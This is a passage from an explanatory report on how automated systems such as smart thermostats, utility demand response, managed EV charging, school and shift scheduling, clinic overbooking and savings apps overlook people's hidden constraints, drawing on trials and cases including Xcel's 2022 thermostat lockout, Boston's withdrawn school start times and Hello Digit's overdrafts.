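Blonz and colleagues split the households into thirds by how much daytime movement the sensors had detected before the trial, as a measure of how often people were home. All three groups saved similar amounts of energy, but only the group most often at home had a measurable loss of comfort. Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., their indoor temperatures were 0.5 to 0.6°F further from what they preferred. The other two-thirds mostly had no discomfort to object to, so their lack of objection is not evidence that they would accept discomfort.

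Blonz and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly automatic, because their measure counts discomfort as zero in any hour without movement. The measure could also entirely miss someone like a night worker in bed at 2 p.m. in a room without a sensor, whose discomfort would count as zero even if the room were too hot for sleep.

The 5% also needs careful interpretation because it covers all households in the sample, including those without the new feature, and counts overrides of people's own schedules. It includes mild days too, when few people would bother to override. On days above 80°F the rate was a little over 6%. Both rates describe ordinary summer days, so they are not directly comparable with Sarran and colleagues' 12.9%, which comes from events that utilities called.

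The comfort results come from people who had bought a smart thermostat, agreed to share its data with researchers, and entered their electricity company and tariff during set-up. About 80% of those invited installed Eco+, but only 367 of the 1,319, or 28%, activated the price feature, which required the company and tariff. Blonz and colleagues think many people didn't know these details or skipped the step.

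It is unclear whether the people who left the feature running agreed to it. The default slider setting was 4, the second strongest, and the average stayed just below 4 for six months. About 72% of users never changed the level they first chose. They may have been content with it, or they may not have thought about it again. Méndez and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In nine years of records from 1,263 California households, 63.4% used only the factory schedules, which differed little in temperature. These households' settings showed no detectable change during the 2020 pandemic, when many people's days at home changed completely. An unchanged setting is therefore weak evidence that the setting still suits the household.

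An average can be correct even if the feature never works for some households. If 10 of the 367 households had to override it every day, they would add less than three percentage points to the override rate. The trial gives a utility good reason to offer the feature widely, but an agent in one of those ten homes would be wrong every afternoon.

### The Colorado lockout

Residents in all these studies could override the automation, but on August 30, 2022, 22,000 Colorado customers of the utility Xcel Energy could not. Temperatures were in the 90s, a power plant in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly, and Xcel declared an energy emergency. It locked the customers' thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's home in Arvada, found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F.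 Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F.

An Xcel vice president, Emmett Romine, replied that it was "a voluntary program". Customers received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. KNSI (2022), a Minnesota radio station, reported that this was the first emergency in Colorado since the service began. Talarico said he had not known that Xcel could lock him out. Whenever he had seen a similar message on the thermostat before, he had been able to override it.

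Those customers had consented by accepting the terms, but the terms had never applied in six years, and customers had learned from ordinary events that they could always change the temperature back. There is a case for a lock, since overrides take away capacity just when the grid is closest to failing, and a blackout would cut off everybody's air conditioning. But a lock works the same way in an empty house and in a house with a sick newborn. It also removes evidence of discomfort, because the override rate during the lockout was zero among customers who couldn't override, and that figure would badly mislead anyone who later used it to measure comfort. One of the two thermostat brands in the California tests offered a setting that blocks overrides, and Olivine left it off.

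### Prices without remote control

A time-of-use tariff charges more for electricity at busy hours and leaves people, rather than a device, to decide how to respond, so its effects need separating from those of automation. Blonz and colleagues' trial isolates automation reasonably well, because nearly all Ontario households were already on time-of-use prices and the invitation changed only what the thermostat did.

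*Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups* (White and Sintov, 2019) used data from 7,487 households in a hot part of the southwestern United States. A utility had randomly assigned each household to stay on its flat rate or move to one of two time-of-use tariffs for the summer. Bills rose on both time-of-use tariffs, but they rose more for households with elderly or disabled members. These households were also less likely to cut their use at peak times or turn down their air conditioning, according to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users*. Sintov said disabled people may face a "forced choice" between running medically necessary equipment and saving money.

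Health outcomes and bill increases followed different patterns across groups. On time-of-use rates, disabled people and Hispanic households were more likely than comparable groups to report seeking medical attention for heat-related conditions. Yet Hispanic and low-income households had smaller bill increases than households outside the groups the study classed as vulnerable. Households with young children had better health outcomes. A rule that treated every disadvantaged group as equally inflexible would have mispredicted several of these results.

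The Hispanic households are the hardest case for an agent that judges success by the bill. Some people may have kept their increases small by putting up with dangerous heat, which the agent would count as successful adjustment. *Thinking about electricity systems for the future*, the researchers' account of the study, suggests that attempts to control bills may have harmed health, particularly among ethnic minorities and disabled people. The averages cannot show whether people fell ill in the same homes that saved, but they do show that lower consumption does not prove a household had flexibility to spare.

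With a price alone, a household that must keep its cooling on pays more but stays cool. If an agent responds to the same price automatically, the household may save money but lose its cooling unless somebody notices and overrides the agent. Adding automation to a tariff like this one could therefore lower the bills of elderly and disabled people while making their homes less safe. White and Sintov's study did not test a tariff combined with automation.

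The Sacramento Municipal Utility District combined remote control with higher prices. Some customers in its thermostat programme also agreed to pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, in return for a discount of 2 cents at most other times that summer. Liddell and colleagues report that these customers cut their use more than those with remote control alone. But until 2026 the utility offered this rate only to customers it called "structural winners", whose past use suggested they would save money on it without changing anything. The larger cuts may be due to the higher price or to the kind of customer who got the offer.

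### Who disappears from the figures

An override rate can fall without anyone becoming more flexible. Bourg and colleagues point out that utilities remove customers who often opt out or deliver small savings. This probably helps explain why utilities report low opt-out rates. Suppose a programme has 1,000 households, of which 900 override 8% of events and 100 override 60% because somebody is ill or sleeps during the day. The overall rate is 13.2%. If the utility removes those 100 households, the rate drops to 8% and the programme looks better run, even though the remaining households override as often as before.

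The utility may have a sound reason to drop these households, because it is paying for reductions it can rely on. But it is a mistake to use the remaining households to estimate how flexible everyone else is. An agent that based its expectations on such a programme would expect too few inflexible users, and it would do worst with the people the programme had dropped. Bourg and colleagues can't say how large the effect is, because utilities don't usually publish the responses of individual devices.

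People decide whether to join a demand-response programme before they have any chance to override it. In a survey by the research firm Parks Associates and the demand-response company Resideo, which Utility Dive reported, 34% of would-be participants worried about comfort or convenience and 29% about someone else controlling their thermostat. Among people who had joined, 69% found events barely noticeable or milder than they had expected. Experience may well have reassured some of them, but people with the most to lose from a hot house also had more reason not to join. About 13% of US households were taking part, and 12% had left a programme. Leaving is not a reliable sign of a constraint, since the most common reason was that the utility had stopped offering the programme.

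Sacramento's utility gave poor responders shorter events instead of dropping them. For one event in 2025, it grouped customers by how long they had saved energy in earlier events. A household that had stopped saving after two hours of a three-hour event joined a two-hour group, and the utility didn't need to know why it had stopped. The utility could get the steady reduction it wanted across the whole event by starting different groups at different times.

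### Asking when the car has to be ready

Car charging is easier to automate than cooling, because a driver usually doesn't care when the battery fills as long as it is full in time. Several trials have asked drivers for that deadline. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared time-of-use prices with managed charging, in which drivers give a departure time and software decides when each car charges. Prices moved charging to cheaper hours but made many cars start together, creating new peaks on local lines. Managed charging avoided these peaks by staggering when the cars charged.

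Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence in *AI in Charge*. They studied a tariff under which AI software controls when customers' cars charge, and randomly varied the financial incentive to join. Over more than a year, the tariff cut household electricity demand at peak hours by 42%, all of which moved to cheaper, cleaner times. Drivers rarely overrode the software, and behaviour was similar in the UK, the US, Germany and Spain. For people who choose such a tariff, overnight charging seems flexible most of the time.

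*If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) tested how many electric car owners would choose managed charging. The researchers worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, an electricity supplier south of San Francisco, and randomized nearly all of its customers known to own an electric car rather than recruiting volunteers. Excluding households with solar panels left 12,174 for analysis. Some received an email offering managed charging with a "ready-by" time. Without a monthly payment, 1.0% enrolled. At $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill, 4.6% did. Across all households that received an offer, the effect on total electricity use was too small to distinguish from zero. Burlig and colleagues add that Metcalfe and colleagues found similarly low enrolment, so the large savings in that trial and the tiny effect in this one are compatible.

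Before enrolling, the California households already used more electricity between midnight and 4 a.m., and less in the afternoon and evening, than households that did not enrol. Many were probably already charging their cars overnight. As with Sacramento's structural winners, the programme attracted people whose routines already suited it. Their low rate of complaint is therefore weak evidence of how well the programme would serve a driver who gets home at 6 p.m. and leaves again at 11 p.m.

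It would also be wrong to count the 95% who didn't enrol as constrained, since many may never have read the email. Some of the reluctance also seems to have been mild. When the supplier offered to monitor charging without controlling it, about twice as many people enrolled as accepted unpaid managed charging. Offering $5 a month for managed charging closed that gap, which suggests a preference, since $5 would not remove a constraint. Among those who did enrol in managed charging, about 20% never used it, though they still received any monthly payment they had been promised. Burlig and colleagues interpret this as a wish to keep control. Some of those drivers may also have been unable to wait, and the charging records don't distinguish between the two explanations.

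A ready-by time also has to come from the right person. In the household with the shared car, if the resident who drives to the office had set up the app and entered 8 a.m., the night worker would still be stranded.

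## Evidence from scheduling tools

School districts, shops and clinics build timetables with software that cannot observe most of the constraints of the people being scheduled. Moving one person in a timetable usually means moving someone else, whereas a utility can let one household skip a thermostat event without affecting the neighbours.

### How Boston chose its start times

Boston staggers its school start times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. In 2017 most of these times still dated from 1990, when the district sorted schools into 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 starts and promised to rotate them every five years, but never did. As a result, 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m. and 33% of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. American paediatricians advise that teenagers start school no earlier than 8:30 a.m.

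The district ran a competition to improve its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the routing program, which let the district take 50 buses off the road and save about $5 million a year. They also describe a second model, which picks a start time t for every school S by minimizing a weighted sum:

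$$\sum_{\alpha} \eta_\alpha \sum_{S,\,S'} c^{\alpha}_{S,\,t_S,\,S',\,t_{S'}}$$

Each α (alpha) is an objective, such as low bus costs, and η (eta) is the weight the district gives it. Each c is the cost, under that objective, of starting school S at one time and school S′ at another. Bus costs depend on pairs of schools because one bus can serve both only if it finishes the first run in time for the second. A cost can also apply to a single school, such as a penalty for starting a high school early. The formula includes only schools, not families.

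The district chose its objectives after asking residents what they valued. It wanted more high schools to start after 8 a.m., fewer elementary schools to finish after 4 p.m., priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and bus savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to distribute good and bad school hours fairly. The School Committee approved this policy unanimously on December 6, 2017, and the district published the new times the next evening.

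*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the new schedule would change start times at about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. In return, the schedule would cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%, and would save the district another $12 million a year.

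### What parents found in the timetable

Within days, parents described constraints that the model did not contain. One three-year-old was fed breakfast slowly overnight through a tube, and her family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Her school, the Henderson, which teaches children with and without disabilities together, was due to open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. At a public meeting covered in the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*, Alan Gentle said his three children would have three different start and finish times, while he had to be at work by 9. "I don't have the option to leave my job at 2:30," he said.

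The Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* describes a meeting on Boston's school start times where Jovani Fox, a single parent, said her five-year-old's school day would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and end at 1:15. She was already paying for care before and after school, and would then need care until 6 p.m. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

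Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew it on December 22, sixteen days after the vote. He wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). The district kept the routing program. Staff run it each summer and adjust the bus schedule by hand through the year, according to Route Fifty (2019).

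### Why the survey had missed these constraints

In the autumn of 2016, the district had asked parents and staff to score their preference for each of eleven start times, from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. It received more than 10,000 responses and also held community meetings.

Some people give high scores to everything, so the team rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 for their least favourite time to 1 for their favourite. This was reasonable for comparing tastes, but it removed most of the difference between disliking a time and being unable to manage it. Suppose two parents both score 7:15 lowest and 8:15 highest. One gives them 5 and 7, and the other, who would lose a job over a 7:15 start, gives them 1 and 7. After rescaling, both parents' scores are 0 and 1. The raw scores would have helped only a little, because a 1 can also mean strong dislike.

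Parents also scored each start time separately. Gentle's difficulty came from the combination of three schools' start times and his working hours, which no score for a single time could express. The model could have accounted for part of this by penalizing schedules in which schools with many siblings in common start at awkward intervals. The district presumably knew which siblings attended which schools, so it could have tried this without another survey.

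The consultation on values set a latest dismissal time but no earliest one. Dismissing pupils at 1:15 satisfies "before 4 p.m." as well as dismissing them at 3:45 does, but parents who thought 4:10 was too late had not agreed to 1:15. Ito notes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have added limits to rule out dismissals around 1:30. The model could also penalize large changes from a school's current time, but avoiding disruption was not among the district's main objectives. Better data would not have fixed either problem, because both came from what the district set the model to optimize.

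The early start the district gave the Henderson is harder to excuse. Special-needs pupils were on the list of priorities, and the school's community had said in the survey that it overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. Officials said they believed earlier times would suit these pupils because the earlier buses were more reliable, but many of the school's families said they could not manage the early start.

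The published timetable worked better than the survey because it gave each family a particular day to check. A parent could compare a 1:15 dismissal with a job, a nurse's hours and another child's bus, and see where they clashed. But the district got this information only after the vote, when it had already presented the times as decided. On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but WBUR noted that it did not offer to rerun the scheduling program for a single school. Chang later admitted that the outreach "was not deep enough". If the district had published the same timetable as a draft, much of the protest would have been useful feedback.

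### Whose constraints the protest showed

Withdrawing the plan left unfair start times in place. Only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Under the new plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods also tended to start later. When Chang cancelled the plan, he said the existing times still contained "institutional inequities", the Associated Press (2017) reported.

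Ito had supported the protest but changed his mind after the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, compared with about 15% of pupils' families in the district. Families that had struggled with a 7:30 start for years had nothing new to protest about. Parents on evening shifts would have found it hard to attend an evening meeting, and families who liked their new times had little reason to go. The protest was therefore a poor guide to which families had the tightest constraints.

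The survey had a similar bias. Fewer people replied at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues say they could not tell from the data whether poorer families needed different times because of their work schedules. They also added three imaginary parents with average views to every school, to steady the scores at schools with few replies. At a school with six parent replies, a third of the parents' score would come from the citywide average.

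Families of colour did not necessarily want the new times. Two civil rights organizations, the Boston branch of the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, opposed the plan, arguing that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility and cannot pay for extra care. The plan shared out early starts equally, but a 1:15 finish that is inconvenient for a family with a nanny may lead a single parent to lose their job.

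Some of the conflict would have remained even if the district had known every family's constraints. With a limited number of buses, starting high schools later means starting other schools earlier. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Parents also disagreed about the best start time, even within a single school. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, the law professor Ellen Goodman argues that families could have explored drafts and might have chosen more stability, which would have meant less equity. Better questions can help show who would be worse off under each choice, but somebody still has to decide, and families need a way to appeal. Goodman points out that Boston's process lacked one.

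### San Francisco's second attempt

Two of the MIT researchers, Delarue and Martin, later worked with the San Francisco school district. The Boston model took about 30 minutes to produce a schedule, but for San Francisco they used a simpler estimate of bus costs that took tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. They gave officials a spreadsheet of thousands of schedules with acceptable costs, where the officials could select constraints and see which schedules met them. All 133 schools changed times in 2021, and the district saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, their study with Zhen Lian.

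INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the change lasted and that a majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a later survey approved of it. The approval was mild. *Surprise?* (2023), a research poster on the survey, puts families' average satisfaction at 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, and African American families' average at 2.98.

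San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways besides the new tool. A state law required later starts, and pupils were learning online when the district chose the times, so families had fewer current routines to disrupt. District officials explored the options, so the tool could bring out a parent's constraint only if an official already knew about it. San Francisco is encouraging evidence that concrete options help policymakers work out what they want, but weaker evidence that they bring out individual families' constraints.

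Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested the general idea on a smaller problem with ten San Francisco schools and three possible start times, which allow 59,049 schedules. An agent proposed schedules to language models that played principals, parents and officials with hidden priorities. It found the best schedule for the simulated person 65% of the time in a full conversation, but only 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the simulated person tried to state everything relevant at the start. Each simulated person's priorities were fixed in advance, so the gain came from drawing out priorities they already had. Real parents may gain more, because seeing a proposal can also make them notice a constraint they hadn't thought of, as happened with the unwashed uniform in the shared household.

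### How shift-scheduling software works

Shops and restaurants face a version of this problem every week. Their scheduling software usually forecasts sales or customer numbers for each hour, converts the forecast into a number of staff, and fills the hours with people who have said they are available. In a simplified form, it minimizes the mismatch between staff needed and staff scheduled:

$$\min_x \sum_h \left| d_h - \sum_i x_{ih} \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{ih} \le a_{ih}$$

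Here d is the number of staff needed in hour h. The variable x is 1 if worker i works that hour and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the worker has declared the hour available. The software therefore treats the availability form as a complete record of when the worker can work. If someone leaves out a limit for fear of getting fewer hours, the software treats an hour they can't work as available.

The formula also leaves out last week's schedule. Suppose two workers have both said they can work Tuesdays and Thursdays. The software can swap their days from one week to the next without penalty, even if one of them has paid for childcare on Tuesday. Both availability forms are accurate, so this mistake comes from the objective. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) make a similar criticism in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*. They say most of these algorithms descend from methods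 for scheduling factory machines and leave out the hidden costs of instability.

Unstable hours are common in the United States. In a representative survey from 2016, which Williams and colleagues cite, 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Forty per cent knew their schedule a week or less in advance. The Shift Project, a survey of American service workers run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, has found that unstable schedules are more strongly associated with psychological distress and poor sleep than low pay is. These associations don't establish that the schedules cause the harm, since people in difficult circumstances may be more likely to end up in jobs with bad schedules.

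### The experiment at Gap

A randomized trial at the clothing retailer Gap gives firmer evidence about the effects of more stable schedules. It ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. All of Gap's American stores had just begun publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The researchers randomly chose 19 of the 28 stores to make further changes. Managers there tried to keep shift times the same across the week and to give each person the same shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of staff at least 20 hours a week, and staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also got extra staff at busy times.

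*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1%, from a 3.3% increase in sales and a 1.8% reduction in labour. The published sales estimate is lower than the 7% rise in median sales given in the 2018 report. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to extra effort and partly to removing obstacles that had kept people from working their scheduled shifts. If they are right, some of the lateness in the other stores came from schedules that staff could not keep. The trial tested the practices as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

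Williams and colleagues also examined why schedules changed so much. Changes in customer traffic, which retailers usually blame, explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers complained about late decisions from headquarters, including changed promotions, visits by executives and wrong delivery figures. One store prepared for 250 boxes and received 11. A program that knew every worker's constraints would still have produced bad schedules from the wrong delivery figures.

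The app let workers who couldn't work a shift post it for a colleague to take, without explaining why. Colleagues took 72% of the shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than 24 hours ahead. Besides helping people plan, early notice of their shifts therefore gave them time to discover a conflict when a colleague was more likely to take the shift.

Some shifts remained hard to give away, especially weekend closings. Of the staff surveyed, 71% said they worked a posted shift themselves if nobody took it, so posting a shift did not prove that they couldn't work it. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, but the average employee didn't get more. If a store has one Saturday closing shift and five people who would rather not work it, better information about each of them will not resolve the conflict.

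### When managers overrule the software

A store manager often knows things that the scheduling software has no data on, such as which employee has evening classes this term, so letting managers change its output might help. The available experiments on overruling forecasts concern stock rather than staff with personal commitments, but they show when human judgement helps.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that merchants at a spare-parts chain who could adjust the forecasts going into an inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92% over automation alone. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which used data from a large retailer, found that overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain. Overrides did harm when managers were responding to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives.

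The benefit of overriding scheduling software depends on what prompted the override. A manager might move a student off a Thursday shift because of an exam the software doesn't know about. A manager might also cut the student's hours on Monday because head office has changed a delivery, which passes the problem down to the person least able to absorb it. Gap's managers made many last-minute changes of the second kind, though some protected their staff by working the worst hours themselves. One reported coming in at 2 a.m. rather than asking an employee to.

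### Overbooked patients

Many clinics overbook, giving two patients the same slot because they expect one not to come, and machine learning can predict which patients are most likely to miss appointments. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied the consequences using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than other patients. The software therefore put Black patients in overbooked slots more often. When both patients in a slot came, one had to wait, and Black patients waited about 30% longer than others overall.

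The standard objective in such systems combines patients' waiting time with the doctor's idle time and overtime, regardless of which patients wait. Samorani and colleagues changed it to protect whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, and the racial gap in waiting times disappeared with almost no loss of efficiency. This part of the harm came from the objective, so a clinic can remove it without learning why anyone missed an appointment. The clinic would still have to balance doctors' idle time against patients' waiting time, because some absences cannot be predicted.

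Equal waits do not help a patient whose appointments are at times they cannot attend. People often miss appointments because they have no transport or cannot leave work, but a prediction based only on attendance treats those circumstances as a trait of the patient. Suppose the night worker from the shared household has missed three of five appointments, all on mornings after a shift, but attends 95% of the time on mornings after a night off. A simple model would give this patient a 60% chance of missing an appointment on any day.

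The clinic now books the worker for a morning after a night off, in the same slot as another patient with a similar record. The model estimates a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both will attend. If both can come that day, the chance is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so one of them will very likely have to wait. The dates of the missed appointments and the hours the patient can attend would have prevented this.

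The error can also reinforce itself. Samorani and colleagues warn that long waits may put patients off and lead to more missed appointments. If the night worker skips the next appointment to avoid losing another free morning, the record will show four missed out of seven, even though the patient attended the one before. The clinic's software will still predict poor attendance and keep double-booking a patient who could have come reliably at the right time.

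## Evidence from nudges and automated saving

A clinic can also respond to missed appointments by sending patients reminders. A reminder is one kind of *nudge*, a prompt or default meant to change behaviour without removing options or changing prices much. The sender usually assumes that the recipient could act and lacks only attention, memory or motivation. *Behavioral Nudges to Improve Credit Card Repayment in the Dominican Republic*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, argues for sending cardholders messages because people forget payment deadlines, underestimate what interest will cost them, or feel so overwhelmed by debt that they put off dealing with it.

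*Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention* (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2019) reports a randomized experiment on a large budgeting platform in the United States and Canada, in which well-timed warnings helped users avoid overdrawing their bank accounts. A warning adds no money to an account, so some of these users must have had a way to avoid an overdraft, such as moving savings or delaying a purchase, that they would otherwise have overlooked.

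Some people will pay a fee whether or not they act on a reminder. Suppose 100 people miss a card payment and each owes a $30 late fee. Sixty forgot, and forty did not have the money. The next month they all get a reminder, and the sixty pay on time. Of the forty, twenty still pay late, and twenty pay on time by overdrawing their bank accounts, which costs them $35 each. Late fees fall from $3,000 to $600, and total fees fall to $1,300. The reminder is a success by either measure, but the twenty people who overdrew are each $5 worse off than the month before.

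### Card reminders in Brazil

*Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) found this pattern in a randomized trial on a Brazilian personal finance platform. The trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), describes 26,069 users who had been charged a credit card late fee in the previous year or so. For two billing cycles in late 2015, the platform sent some of them phone notifications about their due dates and the fees for paying late. One group also got earlier messages encouraging them to set money aside for the bill. A control group of about 10,000 got no messages.

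The reminders cut late-payment fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%. These percentages apply to different amounts of money, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect on total fees. People with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more in total fees, while everyone else paid 15% less. In the earlier estimates that accompany the registration, 31% of the users who avoided a late payment incurred an overdraft fee instead.

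Medina explains the result through attention. A message about the card bill makes that bill seem more important than it is, so people pay it and neglect the balance of the account they pay it from. If so, a more complete message could have helped the users who lost money. A simpler explanation is that some of them did not have enough money for the bill and everything else that month, so the reminder only changed which company charged them a fee. The record of fees would be the same in either case, but inattentive users need to see the bill and the balance together, while users without the money need a later due date or a smaller payment.

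An agent connected to a user's bank account has some evidence about whether the user forgot to pay or lacked the money. When assigning users to groups, Medina took account of whether each had enough in their checking accounts at the time of an earlier late fee. Forgetting is a plausible reason for paying late if the money was there, but a more prominent reminder is unlikely to help someone who didn't have it. Medina suggests targeting reminders at the people likely to benefit. A record of past overdrafts, which the agent can read, would have screened out the group that lost on average, but it would also have excluded some people who had merely forgotten to pay.

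Prompts to save do not always lead people to borrow. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) analysed an experiment on 3.1 million people in which a bank sent some of its customers text messages encouraging them to save. The most responsive customers increased their savings by 5.1% by spending less, and had no more credit card debt than before. A nudge should work best for these people, since they had spending they could cut. The result is only weak evidence about customers who had nothing to cut.

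A nudge can also change the action it targets without improving the outcome. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested a card enrolment screen that made it harder to choose automatic payment of exactly the monthly minimum. The share of cardholders who set up that option fell from 36.9% to 9.6%. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues report in a later version that the nudge had not significantly reduced credit card debt after six months. Many people had chosen an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum, and those with automatic payments made fewer extra payments by hand. Others had not set up automatic payment at all, so they missed more payments. Lack of money would explain such small increases, but so would a wish to do no more than necessary. An agent that judged the nudge only by choices on the enrolment screen would have mistaken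 it for a large success.

### Hello Digit's "no overdraft guarantee"

Someone who receives a reminder at a bad time can ignore it. Automated saving removes that protection, because the software moves the money itself. The company Hello Digit charged $5 a month for such a service. Customers gave it access to their checking accounts, and its algorithm used the data to decide when and how much to save. It then transferred the money to an account that the company held for the customers' benefit. The company said the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee", under which it promised to repay the fee if a transfer caused an overdraft.

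The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, found that Hello Digit's transfers routinely caused overdrafts. According to the CFPB, the company received complaints about overdrafts every day and nearly 70,000 requests for repayment from 2017 onwards, and it often refused to pay. The lawyers Goodman and Tilley (2022) write in *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* that, according to the agency, 1–2% of users incurred overdrafts because of the service.

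Much of what determines how much a person can afford to save doesn't appear in their checking account. Suppose a tenant has $900 on the last day of the month and owes $870 in rent tomorrow. The tenant has just moved in, so the account shows no earlier payments to this landlord. Because the balance is higher than usual, the algorithm moves $50 to savings. The rent then leaves the account $20 overdrawn, and the bank charges $35. At 1% annual interest, the $50 would take more than 50 years to earn that back.

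Not all of Hello Digit's errors were of this kind. Goodman and Tilley report the CFPB's allegation that the company knew its algorithm sometimes used stale or inaccurate data. Engineers can reduce errors from old balances by checking the account again just before each transfer. But even a current balance would not have shown the tenant's rent. The tenant would have had to tell the company about it, or the algorithm would have had to leave enough in each account to cover expenses it could not foresee, which means saving less for everybody.

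The company's legal violations were separate from these limits. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, summarises the finding that Hello Digit had known from the start that its algorithm could not precisely predict a suitable amount to withdraw, and that transfers routinely caused overdrafts. The company still advertised "the perfect amount" and "no overdrafts". It also denied repayments it had promised and kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after saying it would not.

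On August 10, 2022, the CFPB ordered Hello Digit to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose claims the company had refused, plus a $2.7 million penalty (*Hello Digit, LLC*, 2022). Hello Digit consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. If each overdraft fee was $35, the minimum redress would cover about 1,950 fees. That number is a poor measure of the total harm because it leaves out the fees Hello Digit had already repaid, as well as problems that repaying a fee weeks later does not fix, such as a failed rent payment.

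The agency's director, Rohit Chopra, said regulators must hold companies to account for "faulty algorithms". Consumer Finance Monitor objected that the announcement seemed intended to cast algorithms in a bad light. The objection is fair as a matter of law, because every violation was a deception, and the order forbids misrepresenting the tool but sets no maximum rate of overdrafts. A company could comply by telling customers plainly that a transfer will sometimes overdraw them. That warning would not have saved the tenant from the fee, but it would have given them a reason to pause saving in the week of the move. With its guarantee, the company instead told customers that they did not need to watch for what the algorithm could not observe.

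### Free rides to the pharmacy

An agent can also make the opposite mistake, guessing that a constraint stops people when it doesn't. Researchers can test such a guess by removing the suspected obstacle for a randomly chosen group and seeing whether behaviour changes.

In November 2022, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues tested whether text reminders and free rides increased COVID-19 booster vaccination among 3.66 million patients of CVS, an American pharmacy chain (*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*). People who live farther from vaccination sites are less likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and in 2021 the White House had arranged free rides with Uber and Lyft. The researchers sent one group a standard text reminder that a booster was waiting for them. Another 50,000 patients got the same reminder and a free return trip with Lyft, six groups got other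 versions of the reminder, and a control group got nothing.

Within 30 days, 5.09% of the control group had received a booster at CVS, compared with 6.09% of people sent the standard reminder and 6.05% of people sent the reminder and offered a ride. Members of the public had predicted that 25.42% of people offered a ride would get vaccinated, and behavioural scientists had predicted 11.89%. Both groups expected the ride offer to work better than every other message.

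So transport was not the obstacle for most of these patients. But everyone in the study had already had a first course of COVID-19 vaccine, and Milkman and colleagues caution that rides might help people who had never gone to a CVS for one. A ride also doesn't help someone who cannot get childcare or time off work. The trial, though large, could not have detected a benefit to one patient in a thousand, and a housebound patient may well have needed the ride.

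The most effective message suggested an appointment on the same weekday, at the same time and at the same pharmacy as the patient's last vaccination. It raised the vaccination rate by 1.20 percentage points, compared with 1.00 for the standard reminder. One possible reason is that patients who could make that slot before can probably make it again. But the message also encouraged people to make a plan, and the trial does not separate the two effects.

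The messages generally worked better in lower-income neighbourhoods. If an agent had withheld the reminder from poorer patients because it assumed they had no transport to a pharmacy, some of the people the reminder helped most would have missed it.

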